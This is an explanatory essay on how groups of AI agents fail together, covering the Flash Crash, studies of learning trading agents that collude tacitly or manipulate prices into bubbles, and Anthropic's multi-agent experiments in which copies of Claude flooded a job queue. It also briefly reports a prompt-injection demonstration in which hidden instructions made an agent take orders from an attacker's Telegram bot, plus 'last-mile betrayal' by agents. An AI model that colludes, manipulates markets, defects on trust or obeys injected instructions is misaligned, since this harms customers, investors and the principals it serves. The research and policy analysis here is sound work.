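# How groups of planning AI agents fail together, and the unusual ways they can coordinate

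## From simple algorithms to agents that plan

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, each of which can affect what the others do or know. Examples include trading programs on one exchange and coding assistants working on the same software. Such a group can fail even when every member does what its maker wanted. This is usually called a systemic failure, a bad outcome for the whole group that comes from interaction and need not come from a fault in any one agent. For a long time these programs were simple and followed rules. Companies now also deploy programs that plan and account for what other programs will do, and it is an open question how much this changes the ways a group can fail.

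### The Flash Crash

The best-known failure among simple programs happened on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes, briefly erasing nearly $1 trillion of market value. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) released the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, that September.

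A mutual fund company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. At 2:32 pm, it started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program's only rule was to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

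This rule is sensible on an ordinary day, when heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, so a seller who keeps to a small share of it should not move the price much. That afternoon, prices were already volatile and buyers were scarce. The first buyers were high-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second), investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures while selling the matching shares or funds. The arbitrageurs' trades spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

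The high-frequency traders did not want to hold a growing number of contracts in a falling market, so they sold too, and each of their trades counted as volume. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2014) used records of every E-mini trade over four days and found that volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. A program that targets 9% of volume tries to sell eight times as fast when volume rises eightfold, even if no new buyers have arrived.

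A second feedback loop ran among the fast traders themselves. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, these traders' programs habitually take the last few contracts available at the current best price just before it moves, then post new orders at the next price. In a calm market, this only speeds up small price changes. When most orders are sales, each drop in price makes the next queue of buy orders run out sooner, which makes the programs act faster again.

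By 2:45:28 the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini had lost 5.1% in thirteen minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4%. Individual shares took longer to settle. Between 2:40 and 3:00 traders made over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. By 3:08 most prices had returned to roughly normal levels.

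Kirilenko and colleagues think that five-second trading pauses help because they stop traders from racing to get ahead of one another and make them return their orders at the same time. Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to reconsider anything.

People still disagree about the cause. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected that the fund's orders were legitimate hedging and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while they ran. CME is right that the orders were a small share, but "less than 9%" is also roughly what the program's rule would produce, and the regulators had criticized selling that way into a thin market. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Their evidence is good, but it doesn't independently support the official account, because the regulators had based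 part of that account on an early version of the same analysis. The researchers also couldn't directly measure the cost that fast traders impose on slower ones, because the CFTC had by then closed its data to academics.

The CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, with spoofing, which means placing orders one does not intend to fill in order to mislead others. It alleged that the spoofing helped create the conditions for the crash. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) records that Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book on several days, including the day of the crash, which is not the same as causing the crash. Two professors at UC Santa Cruz and a colleague at Stanford Law School (2016) argued that Sarao was most likely not responsible. They found the data consistent with the regulators'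 original explanation, a large sell order in a fragile market.

CFTC Commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", which still seems about right. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant because their parts interact in complicated ways and trouble in one quickly spreads to the next. None of these explanations requires a program that had the goal of causing a crash or that predicted one.

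### What planning adds

The fund's selling program is a clear example of a reactive algorithm, a system that maps the current situation to an action by a fixed or learned rule, without forecasting what follows. It set the size of its orders from the previous minute's trading volume. The high-frequency programs are closer to planning, because they predict the next price move and try to trade before it happens. But they predict only a moment ahead, and nothing in the accounts of the crash suggests that they forecast how their own selling would affect other traders a minute later.

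A planning agent predicts how its actions will change later states and other agents' responses, and uses those predictions to choose what to do. This makes three things possible that matter for groups.

A planning agent can anticipate others. If one had been in charge of the fund's sale, it could have asked who would buy the contracts and what those buyers would do next, and it would probably have sold more slowly. But if the other traders also planned, one of them might notice at 2:45 that a large seller was following a 9% rule and might have another 40,000 contracts to go. It could sell first and buy back at a lower price, or trade back and forth to raise the volume and make the seller hurry. It is therefore unclear whether planning would make markets more or less stable, and learning traders have built and burst price bubbles together, as the next section describes. *Multi-Agent Risks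 from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that agents built on language models can be remarkably sophisticated at modelling other agents, and that systems derived from the same underlying model may find it easier still to reason about one another.

It can also accept a loss now for a gain later. A program that takes the best immediate payoff will never sell at a loss to win a customer's trust. A planner may, and what it does with the trust is another matter. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call one version last-mile betrayal: an agent behaves well over many dealings and defects when the stakes are highest. Say a seller's agent loses $5 on each of ten small orders and then takes $500 for an eleventh that it never delivers. Judged one at a time, the first ten deals look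 generous. The same patience supports honest cooperation, where an agent passes up a quick profit because it expects its partner to remember. (A learned rule can imitate either pattern if its training rewarded it. The planner can work the pattern out in a situation that it has not met before.)

Finally, a planning agent can search for means that nobody provided. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which agents playing hide-and-seek against each other learned to use tools and coordinate in sophisticated ways, although the game was simple. Those agents found these strategies by trial and error over a long training period, whereas a planning agent can do some of the searching during a task. Reid and colleagues treat this as a separate risk factor, since an agent may open new channels or reach outside services that its operators never considered when they set its limits. They cite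 a demonstration in which researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs planted hidden instructions that led an agent to set up a new chat connection and take orders from an attacker's bot over Telegram. The idea came from the attacker in that case, but in the later incident at Hugging Face, isolated test agents organised an attack themselves.

### What a language-model agent is

Chess engines and self-driving cars also look ahead, but the planning agents that now attract most concern are language models with software around them. The model produces reasoning and decisions as text, and tools turn that text into actions such as running code, searching the web, sending a message or placing an order. The agent usually has memory, and it has instructions from a principal, the person or organisation it works for. The software runs the model in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries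 it out and returns the result, and the model plans the next step. Reid and colleagues treat this loop as what makes a system an agent, so a model that answers once and stops is not one by their definition.

They also caution that by "plan" they mean that the system produces output we would associate with planning if it came from a person. This leaves open whether anything like human thought lies behind the output, and the failures discussed below do not depend on the answer.

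An owner can run as many copies of one specification as they will pay for, each with its own context. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other industry representatives in mid-2026 and found that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Coding was the main exception, because commercial coding tools start several worker agents in parallel. Elsewhere, agents tended to interact by accident, through a calendar or document that several of them could edit.

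### Three kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents according to whether we want the agents to cooperate and how closely their goals agree.

**Miscoordination** occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on US driving conventions, under which cars pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull left. They then put both models on the same simulated road. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, even though each model was following a good rule. Two models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

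**Conflict** here means any case in which agents with different goals end up worse off than they would have been under an agreement they could have made. One example in the survey is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If everyone's assistant does this, nobody can find a table, and the restaurants are left half empty.

**Collusion** is cooperation where we wanted competition or independent work. For example, two shops' pricing agents might cooperate to keep prices high, at their customers' expense. If they do this only by watching each other's prices, with no agreement or messages, the collusion is tacit.

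Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about others. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' own incentives work against the outcome we want and greater skill may make the problem worse. I find this distinction useful mostly as a warning against assuming that better models will fix every kind of failure.

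Hammond and colleagues classify the Flash Crash under network effects and destabilising dynamics, conditions that can produce failures whatever the agents want. It fits none of the three categories neatly, because the traders shared no goal and weren't negotiating, and nobody has shown that they colluded.

### How one agent's choice comes to depend on another's

All of these failures need some link between the agents, and so does any remedy that relies on their cooperation. A coordination channel is anything that lets one agent's choice depend on another's. Only some channels look like communication:

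- Messages, either in ordinary language or in a fixed format between programs. A message can also hide inside an innocent one, for instance in the choice of words.
- Traces in a shared environment. One agent edits a file or uses up a resource, and another finds the change later.
- Prices and bids. In 2010 the traders needed no other channel.
- Predictability. Two agents with the same model or training may make the same choice without any contact, and each may be able to count on that. When agents tend to choose alike for such reasons, their behaviour is correlated.

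The last of these is the hardest to oversee. An overseer can read messages and record file edits, but two copies that think alike leave no exchange to inspect.

### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory can describe what planners do when each is thinking about the other. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, which makes it stable but not necessarily good. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, which is why the two driving models could each be sensible and still block the ambulance.

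The standard example of a bad one is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the game when it is played once. Better forecasting does not help, because a player who predicts the other's move perfectly still does best to defect.

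Repetition changes this. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *w*, and both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. Continued cooperation is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). Defecting now is worth 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation does at least as well when *w* is one half or more. A player who cooperates gives up 2 points now to protect 2 points in every later round, which is the simplest case of accepting a loss now for a gain later. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, so a high enough *w* makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

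Whether cooperation is good depends on what A and B represent. If they are countries deciding whether to limit their fishing, 3, 3 is the outcome to hope for and 1, 1 is conflict. If they are shops and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, 3, 3 is collusion, and the table leaves out the customers who pay those prices.

### Are these failures new?

Writers disagree about whether any of this is new. In an analysis prepared for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues write that each of the failures that arise when agents serve principals with different interests "has a long-studied counterpart in human markets". People overused common land, colluded tacitly over prices and bargained in bad faith long before there were computers. If that comparison is right, much of the remedy already exists. Communities have kept shared pastures and fisheries going with monitoring, enforceable quotas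 and penalties that rise with each offence, and companies know how to separate duties and keep audit trails.

The case for novelty rests mainly on copying, speed and shared models. Hammond and colleagues argue that easy duplication allows much larger networks of agents, that machine speed leaves people less time to step in, and that many agents that look independent may run on a handful of underlying models. A flaw in one such model would then appear in all of those agents at once. Reid and colleagues accept much of this, so both sides can cite them. Elsewhere in the same work they call some failures "genuinely new", and point out that independently minded employees would not all make the identical error, as thousands of copies of an agent can. They add that the threat of dismissal or legal liability does not deter an agent whose identity lasts only as long as its task.

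Part of the disagreement is over what counts as new. Traders who used similar strategies and watched the same signals were already selling together in 2010. Hammond and colleagues discuss that case and claim that shared models could greatly amplify the problem. A sceptic can accept this and still call it an old problem on a larger scale. The reply is that scale and speed can determine whether a remedy works. The five-second halt worked on the E-mini because all trading in that contract went through one exchange, which could stop everyone at once. Agents that interact on the open internet have no common point where they could all be stopped.

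## Trading agents that build and burst price bubbles together

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put several learning programs into one simulated market, each trading for its own profit. These programs were reactive, and they learned to compete less hard, at other investors' expense. In a follow-up, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the same three finance professors gave their traders the ability to plan. The planners learned to push the price away from the asset's value and then exit their positions together, taking their profit from investors who had followed the trend. Nobody told the programs in either study to cooperate, and they could not message one another.

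### How a Q-learning trader learns

The programs use reinforcement learning, which means that they try actions, see what each one earns, and come to favour those that pay. Their particular method is Q-learning. As Goldstein explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 Forum, a Q-learning agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of a situation and an action. The entry Q(*s*, *x*) estimates how much the agent will earn, now and later, if it takes action *x* in situation *s*. After each trade the agent corrects the entry that it has just used:

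Q(*s*, *x*) ← (1 − *α*) · Q(*s*, *x*) + *α* · [*u* + *ρ* · max Q(*s′*, *x′*)]

*u* is the profit from the trade, *s′* is the agent's next situation, and "max" picks the best entry available there. The number *ρ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future profits count. The number *α* sets how much weight the new experience gets against everything learned before, so an agent with a high *α* forgets quickly. The square bracket follows Dou and colleagues' equation for each trader's problem, in which the value of a situation is the most the trader can expect from current profit plus the discounted value of the next situation.

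As a made-up example, suppose *α* is 0.1, *ρ* is 0.9, and the best entry in the next situation is always 20, which is 18 after discounting. A large trade has an entry of 20 and a small trade has an entry of 19. If the large trade earns its usual 2, the bracket comes to 20 and the entry doesn't change. If it loses 18 through bad luck, the bracket comes to 0 and the entry falls to 0.9 × 20, or 18. This is below the small trade's 19, so the agent will choose the small trade next time.

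A Q-learner sometimes tries an action at random, because an agent that always took the action it currently rates highest would never learn how well the others work. It does this often at first and less as its estimates improve.

Q-learning is reactive in the sense used here, and Goldstein also calls the basic version "reactive Q-learning". But a Q-learner can still act patiently without forecasting anything. Each entry includes a share of the profit that usually came afterwards, so the algorithm can learn to give up profit today when doing so has tended to bring more later.

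### How reactive traders learned to hold back

The simulated market in the collusion study extends the economist Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model. A few informed speculators know what the asset is worth in each period. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value, so their orders are effectively random. Many small investors buy more when the price is low and less when it is high, regardless of news. A market maker sets the price, trying to limit both pricing errors and the cost of holding unsold stock.

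Suppose the asset is worth more than its price. Every speculator wants to buy, but each purchase pushes the price up and leaves less profit for the others. If they formed a cartel, they would all buy less and earn more. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that the rest of the market is better off when the speculators "defect", because their heavier buying moves the price towards the asset's real value.

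Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learners and compared their profits with those under full competition and under a perfect cartel. Over a wide range of conditions, the learners earned more than they would have under full competition. Goldstein reports that this happened when the market had little noise or a lot, but not in between, and the explanation differs between the two cases.

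With little noise, the learners found what economists call a price-trigger strategy. Each trades gently as long as the price stays near the level that gentle trading would produce. When the price strays too far, they all switch to aggressive trading, which cuts everyone's profit. A speculator who takes extra profit today therefore earns less afterwards. An agent can make this threat using only a lookup table because the previous period's price is part of the situation it looks up. The table can hold one trade for periods after a normal price and a larger one for periods after an abnormal price.

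Dou and colleagues also worked out mathematically when perfectly rational speculators could sustain such an arrangement. The speculators must be able to detect cheating from prices, and their own trades must not move the price so much that their private knowledge becomes worthless. Both conditions can hold only when noise is low and prices are not already close to the best estimate of the asset's value. They proved that price-trigger collusion among rational traders is otherwise impossible.

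The learners colluded there anyway, through what the researchers call "artificial stupidity", as the illustration above shows. In a noisy market, a large trade sometimes loses badly by chance. One such loss can push its entry below that of a safer trade. The agent then stops making the large trade, so its entry never gets corrected. A lucky gain does get corrected. If the large trade happens to earn 22, its entry rises to 22, the agent keeps making that trade, and ordinary results gradually bring the entry back towards 20. Along the way, another bad loss may cause the agent to abandon the trade. Large trades have the most variable results, so they are the ones the agents stop making.

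All the learners come to trade cautiously in this way, as a cartel would have them do. Each would earn more by trading more aggressively, but its table underestimates the profit from doing so, and it rarely tests that estimate. Dou and colleagues call this a self-confirming equilibrium, which is weaker than an ordinary equilibrium because the agents need to be right only about the actions they actually take. "In the long run, it's good for them," Goldstein told Fortune (2025) about both mechanisms.

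The evidence that these are separate mechanisms is fairly convincing, because they respond differently to the same changes. Less noise strengthens price-trigger collusion and weakens the kind that comes from bad learning. Giving more weight to future profits also strengthens price-trigger collusion, as expected if a threat sustains it, but makes little difference to the other kind. Faster forgetting raises profits where the collusion comes from bad learning. Price-trigger colluders also take their profits mainly from the small investors who ignore news, while the timid learners take theirs from the noise traders.

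The damage to the market is similar in both cases. Liquidity falls, so it becomes harder to trade without moving the price. Prices also become less informative because the best-informed traders are holding back. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI (2026)*, a review of research on how trading works, adds a reason to worry about the bad-learning route in particular. A market of foolish traders can still produce sensible prices, but only if their mistakes are independent and cancel out. Learners with similar training data or the same underlying model may make the same mistakes.

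In the simulations, every speculator ran the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this similarity helped but wasn't strictly necessary, and they expect traders to converge on similar algorithms anyway. They argue that if one speculator adopted a better algorithm, the others would upgrade too, until nobody made much profit, so it is in all of their interests to keep their algorithms basic. This is the least persuasive part of the paper, because a firm that could upgrade first would earn more for a while, which tempts each firm to upgrade whatever the others do. Firms seem likelier to end up alike because many of them buy or build on the same model, a possibility the paper also mentions.

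### What changes when the traders can plan

Holding back is simple to learn because traders only have to repeat the same small trade. But to build a bubble, several traders have to buy when the price already looks high, wait, and then sell. The buying and waiting make sense only because of the sale that follows.

The market in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* has three groups that matter:

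- Positive-feedback investors buy because the price has been rising and sell because it has been falling. They are also known as trend followers or momentum traders.
- Arbitrageurs trade against prices that look wrong. In a textbook market they would sell as soon as the price rose above the asset's value, and the bubble would end there. Here they are constrained, so they can't trade enough to correct the price.
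- The informed speculators know the asset's value, and there are few enough of them that each one's trades affect the price.

Dou and colleagues gave the speculators learning algorithms with an explicit planning module. Goldstein calls this "coupled Q-learning" and says it gives the algorithm some structure for anticipating how events will develop and planning accordingly. A reactive learner estimates the value of an action such as "buy 10 units at this price" from how such purchases turned out before. A planner can also take into account that buying now will raise the price, that the higher price will attract trend followers, and that their buying will create a good opportunity to sell.

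When the asset's value rose for a real reason, the speculators bought heavily at the same time and pushed the price above the new value. Trend followers joined in, then the speculators gradually sold and the price fell back to that value. The speculators profited from both the exaggerated rise and the fall. The strategy also works in reverse, with speculators driving the price below value in what the researchers call a negative bubble. When trend-following was strong, the planners reliably converged on such strategies.

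The speculators coordinated through the price and the news about the asset's value. All the informed speculators saw that news, so it probably also served as a shared signal to start. No speculator sent a message or had a built-in goal of manipulating anyone.

Goldstein reports that this path differs both from competitive trading and from what reactive Q-learners do, which is unusually direct evidence that planning can change how a group fails. Reactive learners would struggle to find the same path, probably because Q-learning passes a later profit back through the table one step at a time, so an early purchase gets credit for the final sale only after many repetitions of the whole sequence. Random experiments by several agents will also seldom produce joint buying followed by joint selling. The comparison is complicated by the fact that the researchers supplied the planning structure. The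 planners found the scheme by themselves, but they started with a better idea of what to look for.

### Why it is hard to leave a bubble together

Dou and colleagues identify two obstacles that don't arise in the same form in ordinary price-fixing. One is time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that suits everybody at the start stops suiting them once a large bubble exists. The other is weak punishment, because a trader who deviates is hard to penalise if no large bubble has formed.

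A example with invented numbers, in a market far simpler than the simulated one, illustrates the first problem. The asset is worth 100, and its price starts there. Each unit bought raises the price by 0.1, and each unit sold lowers it by 0.1. A trader pays or receives the average price over the course of an order. After the speculators trade, trend followers add 1.5 times the last price change to the price. Two speculators each buy 10 units and later sell them.

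| Step | Price afterwards | Average price of the trades |
|---|---|---|
| Both speculators buy | 102 | 101 |
| Trend followers buy | 105 | 103.5 |
| Both speculators sell | 103 | 104 |
| Trend followers sell | 100 | 101.5 |

Each speculator buys at 101 and sells at 104, making 30. The trend followers buy 30 units at 103.5 and sell them at 101.5, so they lose 60, which equals the speculators' combined gain, and the price returns to where it began.

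One speculator acting alone would earn 15. Its ten units lift the price only to 101, the followers take it to 102.5, and the speculator buys at an average of 100.5 and sells at an average of 102. Two speculators acting together each earn twice as much because the followers respond to the larger rise.

Now suppose both agents have bought, the price is 105, and one sells just before the other. The first seller gets an average of 104.5 and makes 35, while the second gets 103.5 and makes 25. Each does better by selling first, and each can predict that the other will try to. If both expect to sell at 105, each gains by selling at 104.9 instead, and if both expect that, each gains by selling slightly sooner still. Each one-point drop in the price at which they both start selling lowers each agent's profit by 10. At 102, before the trend followers have bought anything, no profit is left. Good forecasting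 by itself makes this worse, because a better forecaster predicts the rush to sell earlier.

The prospect of more bubbles can keep both agents to the plan. If the two never cooperate again after one early sale, and each makes 15 alone in every later round, then selling early gains 5 once and loses 15 in each of those rounds. By the same calculation as for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, keeping to the plan pays if the chance of another round is at least one in four. That condition isn't demanding, but detecting an early sale is harder, because the slower seller sees only an average price half a point lower than expected. If random orders regularly move the price by a whole point, the slower seller can't tell cheating from bad luck, and a rule that punishes every disappointing price would soon end the cooperation by mistake.

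The second obstacle arises at the beginning. The quickest way to punish a fellow speculator is to dump one's own holdings and crash the price, which hurts when the price is far above the asset's value. If somebody has held back during the buying stage and the price has hardly moved, it has little room to fall.

According to Dou and colleagues, the planning agents overcame both problems with what they call compounded price-trigger rules. Goldstein writes that these resemble the price triggers in the collusion study, but that the more complex scheme takes more to sustain. In both studies, then, traders discipline one another by watching the price, but the reactive traders enforced a single price level, while the planners enforce a whole path of prices.

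### Would this happen in a real market?

Nobody has shown that trading agents build and burst bubbles together in real markets. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms, so they cannot reliably look for the pattern in trading records. Dou and colleagues note that Gary Gensler, as chair of the SEC, described machines in high-frequency trading as already behaving cooperatively without human input, but they add that the mechanism behind such collusion remains unclear. Still, the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and large hedge funds are adopting AI.

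Goldstein argues that simulations of this kind are more credible than laboratory experiments on people, because people may behave differently in a laboratory, whereas trading algorithms "do not know the difference" between the simulated market and the real one. This is a fair point about Q-learners, but the markets themselves may differ. A simulated market can keep the same rules for as long as the learners need, while real markets change before traders have finished learning about them. Dou and colleagues claim less for the collusion study, which they describe as qualitative and a "proof-of-concept demonstration".

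The trend followers are probably the weakest part of the illustration. They lose 60 every time and keep trading the same way. Real momentum investors would run out of money, change their strategy, or hire planning agents of their own. New ones might replace them, as tends to happen in real bubbles, but the speculators' profits depend on a steady supply of people who don't learn from their losses.

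In the collusion study's theoretical model, price-trigger collusion gets harder as speculators are added, but *Deep Learning to Trade (2025)* reports a different problem when many AI traders interact. Its traders behaved in qualitatively similar ways to a perfectly informed rational trader, but they fell short when many of them interacted, because each one's experiments added noise to the prices the others were learning from. Their profits fell, which is some reassurance about cartels, but market efficiency and liquidity were also below the benchmark, and nobody gained.

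Agents of different kinds may find it harder to coordinate. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion (2026)* paired a seller that used a language model with one that used Q-learning, in a pricing game rather than a stock market. The language model held its price at 1.59, reasoning that this would encourage cooperation. The Q-learner could not interpret the price as a signal and kept jumping between prices, and the language model eventually cut its own price to 1.51. The pair never settled at a stable high price. Real markets will contain such mixtures, so the collusion study, which used identical learners, may overstate how easily agents cooperate.

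Most planning agents that firms now deploy are language models, which is another reason to be unsure how much the results from Q-learners apply to them. In simulated markets, some language models traded close to the asset's real value, while others reproduced the bubbles that human subjects create in laboratories.

Another simulation, built by a different researcher, offers some support. In an abstract for a conference of the *Journal of Investment Management* (JOIM, 2025), Markus Pelger of Stanford University describes a simulation with deep reinforcement learning in which the better-informed algorithmic traders engaged in manipulation and the market could become inefficient and unstable.

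Planning agents can also stabilise a market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji presented a related paper, *The Impact of AI-Powered Trading on Financial Instability*, in the Association of Financial Economists' *AI, Labor and Finance* session (2026). Bubbles often last because no single arbitrageur is strong enough to burst one and arbitrageurs fail to act together. The paper finds that AI arbitrageurs can learn to act together and correct the price without communicating. They can also learn to ride the bubble and sell before it bursts. Their coordination might therefore calm prices or inflate them, depending on the market, and the strength of trend-following appears to be one of the deciding factors.

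The Flash Crash did not require any program to try to cause it, but the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has warned that autonomous trading bots might learn that volatility is profitable and act to cause it, according to Gizmodo. The planning study shows in detail how that could work in a market built to allow it.

### What Goldstein would change in regulation

Regulators have traditionally acted against collusion only when they had evidence of explicit communication or intent. Goldstein thinks this standard was reasonable for people, who find it hard to keep up a conspiracy without talking about it. It fails for learning algorithms, which can reach the same outcome without communication or intent. If the traders in either study were real, an investigator who read all their messages and their owners' instructions would find nothing incriminating.

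Goldstein therefore suggests that regulators of markets with many algorithms should pay attention to collusive outcomes and the mechanisms behind them, even where nobody communicated or meant any harm. Goldstein considers the case stronger for manipulation than for collusion, since manipulation threatens the market's stability as well as its liquidity and price quality. The paper also argues that studying each algorithm in isolation is not enough, because these algorithms adapt to an environment made up largely of other algorithms. A regulator who accepted this would want to test trading programs together, in simulated markets like those described here.

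Goldstein does not propose a specific rule, and one would be hard to write. A trader who holds back in a noisy market may be colluding by accident or may just be careful, and an outsider can't tell which. Punishing firms for modest trading would be strange. Bubbles are a better target because regulators could at least define the pattern, in which several informed traders keep buying when the price is well above the asset's value and then sell at nearly the same time. Regulators would still need a decent estimate of that value while the price was moving.

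The collusion study also suggests that some simple fixes would backfire. Adding noise to prices, so that traders can't monitor one another, would weaken price-trigger collusion but strengthen the kind that comes from bad learning. Making sure that firms don't all get their trading models from one supplier looks more promising. Dou and colleagues compare a shared supplier to the "hub" in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, where firms coordinate through a common partner without dealing with each other directly. Treating the supplier as a hub would give regulators a company to question even when the traders have not communicated.

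Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or anticipate the agents. Goldstein's approach depends on regulators recognising what the algorithms are doing. If Brunnermeier is right, they may often fail to, and it would be safer to limit the damage in advance. He recommends separating markets so that a human fallback survives, and giving central banks simpler, more robust rules with less deliberate ambiguity about what they will do.

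## Similar agents that overload a shared resource

The speculators in the bubble study had to learn to act together, and they profited when they did. Agents that share a model may act together from the start, which can hurt all of them if they go for the same limited resource. For example, a driver can save time by taking a side street around a traffic jam, but if a navigation program gives every driver the same advice, the jam moves to the side street.

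### What happened when Anthropic put copies of Claude together

In August 2026, the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. The team, which tests the models for dangers, had put groups of Claude agents into shared software projects, simulated markets and other tasks. The experiments used Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and the more powerful Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, though not every model took part in every experiment. This section discusses the results on conformity, and later sections discuss the pricing agents and rival coding agents.

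In an early version of one test, 30 agents running the same model came online at the same moment to build a computer game. Each agent could create a branch, a separate line of work on the project's code, and name it anything. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the team asked another group to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures.

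Anthropic explains this by noting that agents differ only in their model, surrounding software and context. When all three are the same, agents tend to act alike even if they have a huge range of options.

The same tendency did more damage than duplicate branch names when agents had to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other means of coordinating, so they set up background programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. These requests came from far fewer decisions, because each agent had to decide only once to start such a program. Similarity may not be the whole explanation. Asking more often probably gives an agent an advantage whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so a group of quite different agents might have flooded the queue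 too, perhaps more slowly.

### How correlation raises the risk of overload

Suppose *N* agents each decide whether to use a resource, and each uses it with probability *p*. Average demand is *Np*. How far demand swings around that average depends on the correlation *r* between any two agents' choices, which is 0 if the choices are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Each agent adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of demand. Each agent also forms a pair with every other agent, which adds *N*(*N* − 1) terms of size *r* · *p*(1 − *p*). Together these give:

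Variance of demand = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

Take 100 agents that each use the resource half the time, and a capacity of 60. Average demand is 50 whatever the correlation.

| | Independent choices (*r* = 0) | Correlated choices (*r* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket in the formula | 1 | 20.8 |
| Variance of demand | 25 | 520 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 22.8 |
| Distance from average demand to capacity | 2 standard deviations | 0.44 standard deviations |
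| Chance of overload | about 2% | about 33% |

Inspecting the agents one at a time would reveal no difference between the two columns, since every agent uses the resource half the time in both. Adding agents and capacity in proportion doesn't fix the problem. The swings would shrink relative to the size of the group if the agents chose independently, but with *r* at 0.2, the standard deviation stays at about 22% of the group however large it gets.

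The 33% comes from a normal approximation, which treats demand as a bell curve, but demand can be distributed differently at the same correlation. If all 100 agents copy a single coin flip in one round out of five and choose independently in the rest, *r* is 0.2 but overload happens in only about 11% of rounds, usually with all 100 agents turning up. If each agent instead follows a shared signal 72% of the time in every round, *r* is again 0.2 but overload happens in about half the rounds.

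Similar agents can also share a bias, which changes *p* instead of *r*. If every agent uses the resource 65% of the time, average demand is 65 and the system is usually overloaded, even when the agents choose independently.

### The El Farol problem

The economist Brian Arthur based a well-known puzzle on a bar in Santa Fe. As *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes it, people decide each week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if attendance stays below some limit. They can't discuss it, so each has to predict attendance from past weeks. A prediction that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded.

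*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, February 2026) tested language models on this problem. Three or four agents repeatedly chose whether to request one unit of a resource that could supply only one or two. They knew the capacity, the size of the group and the number of requests in recent rounds, but they could not communicate. An agent gained a point if it made a request and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it held back and there was not enough. Otherwise it lost a point. Mori and Johnson also gave agents personalities such as "optimist" or "contrarian", and ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds.

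With four agents and two units, the larger, more capable models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models from the same three companies. Four agents flipping coins would have overloaded it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how randomness was added, so model size may not explain the gap between the larger and smaller models. They report no margin of error for either group's rate.

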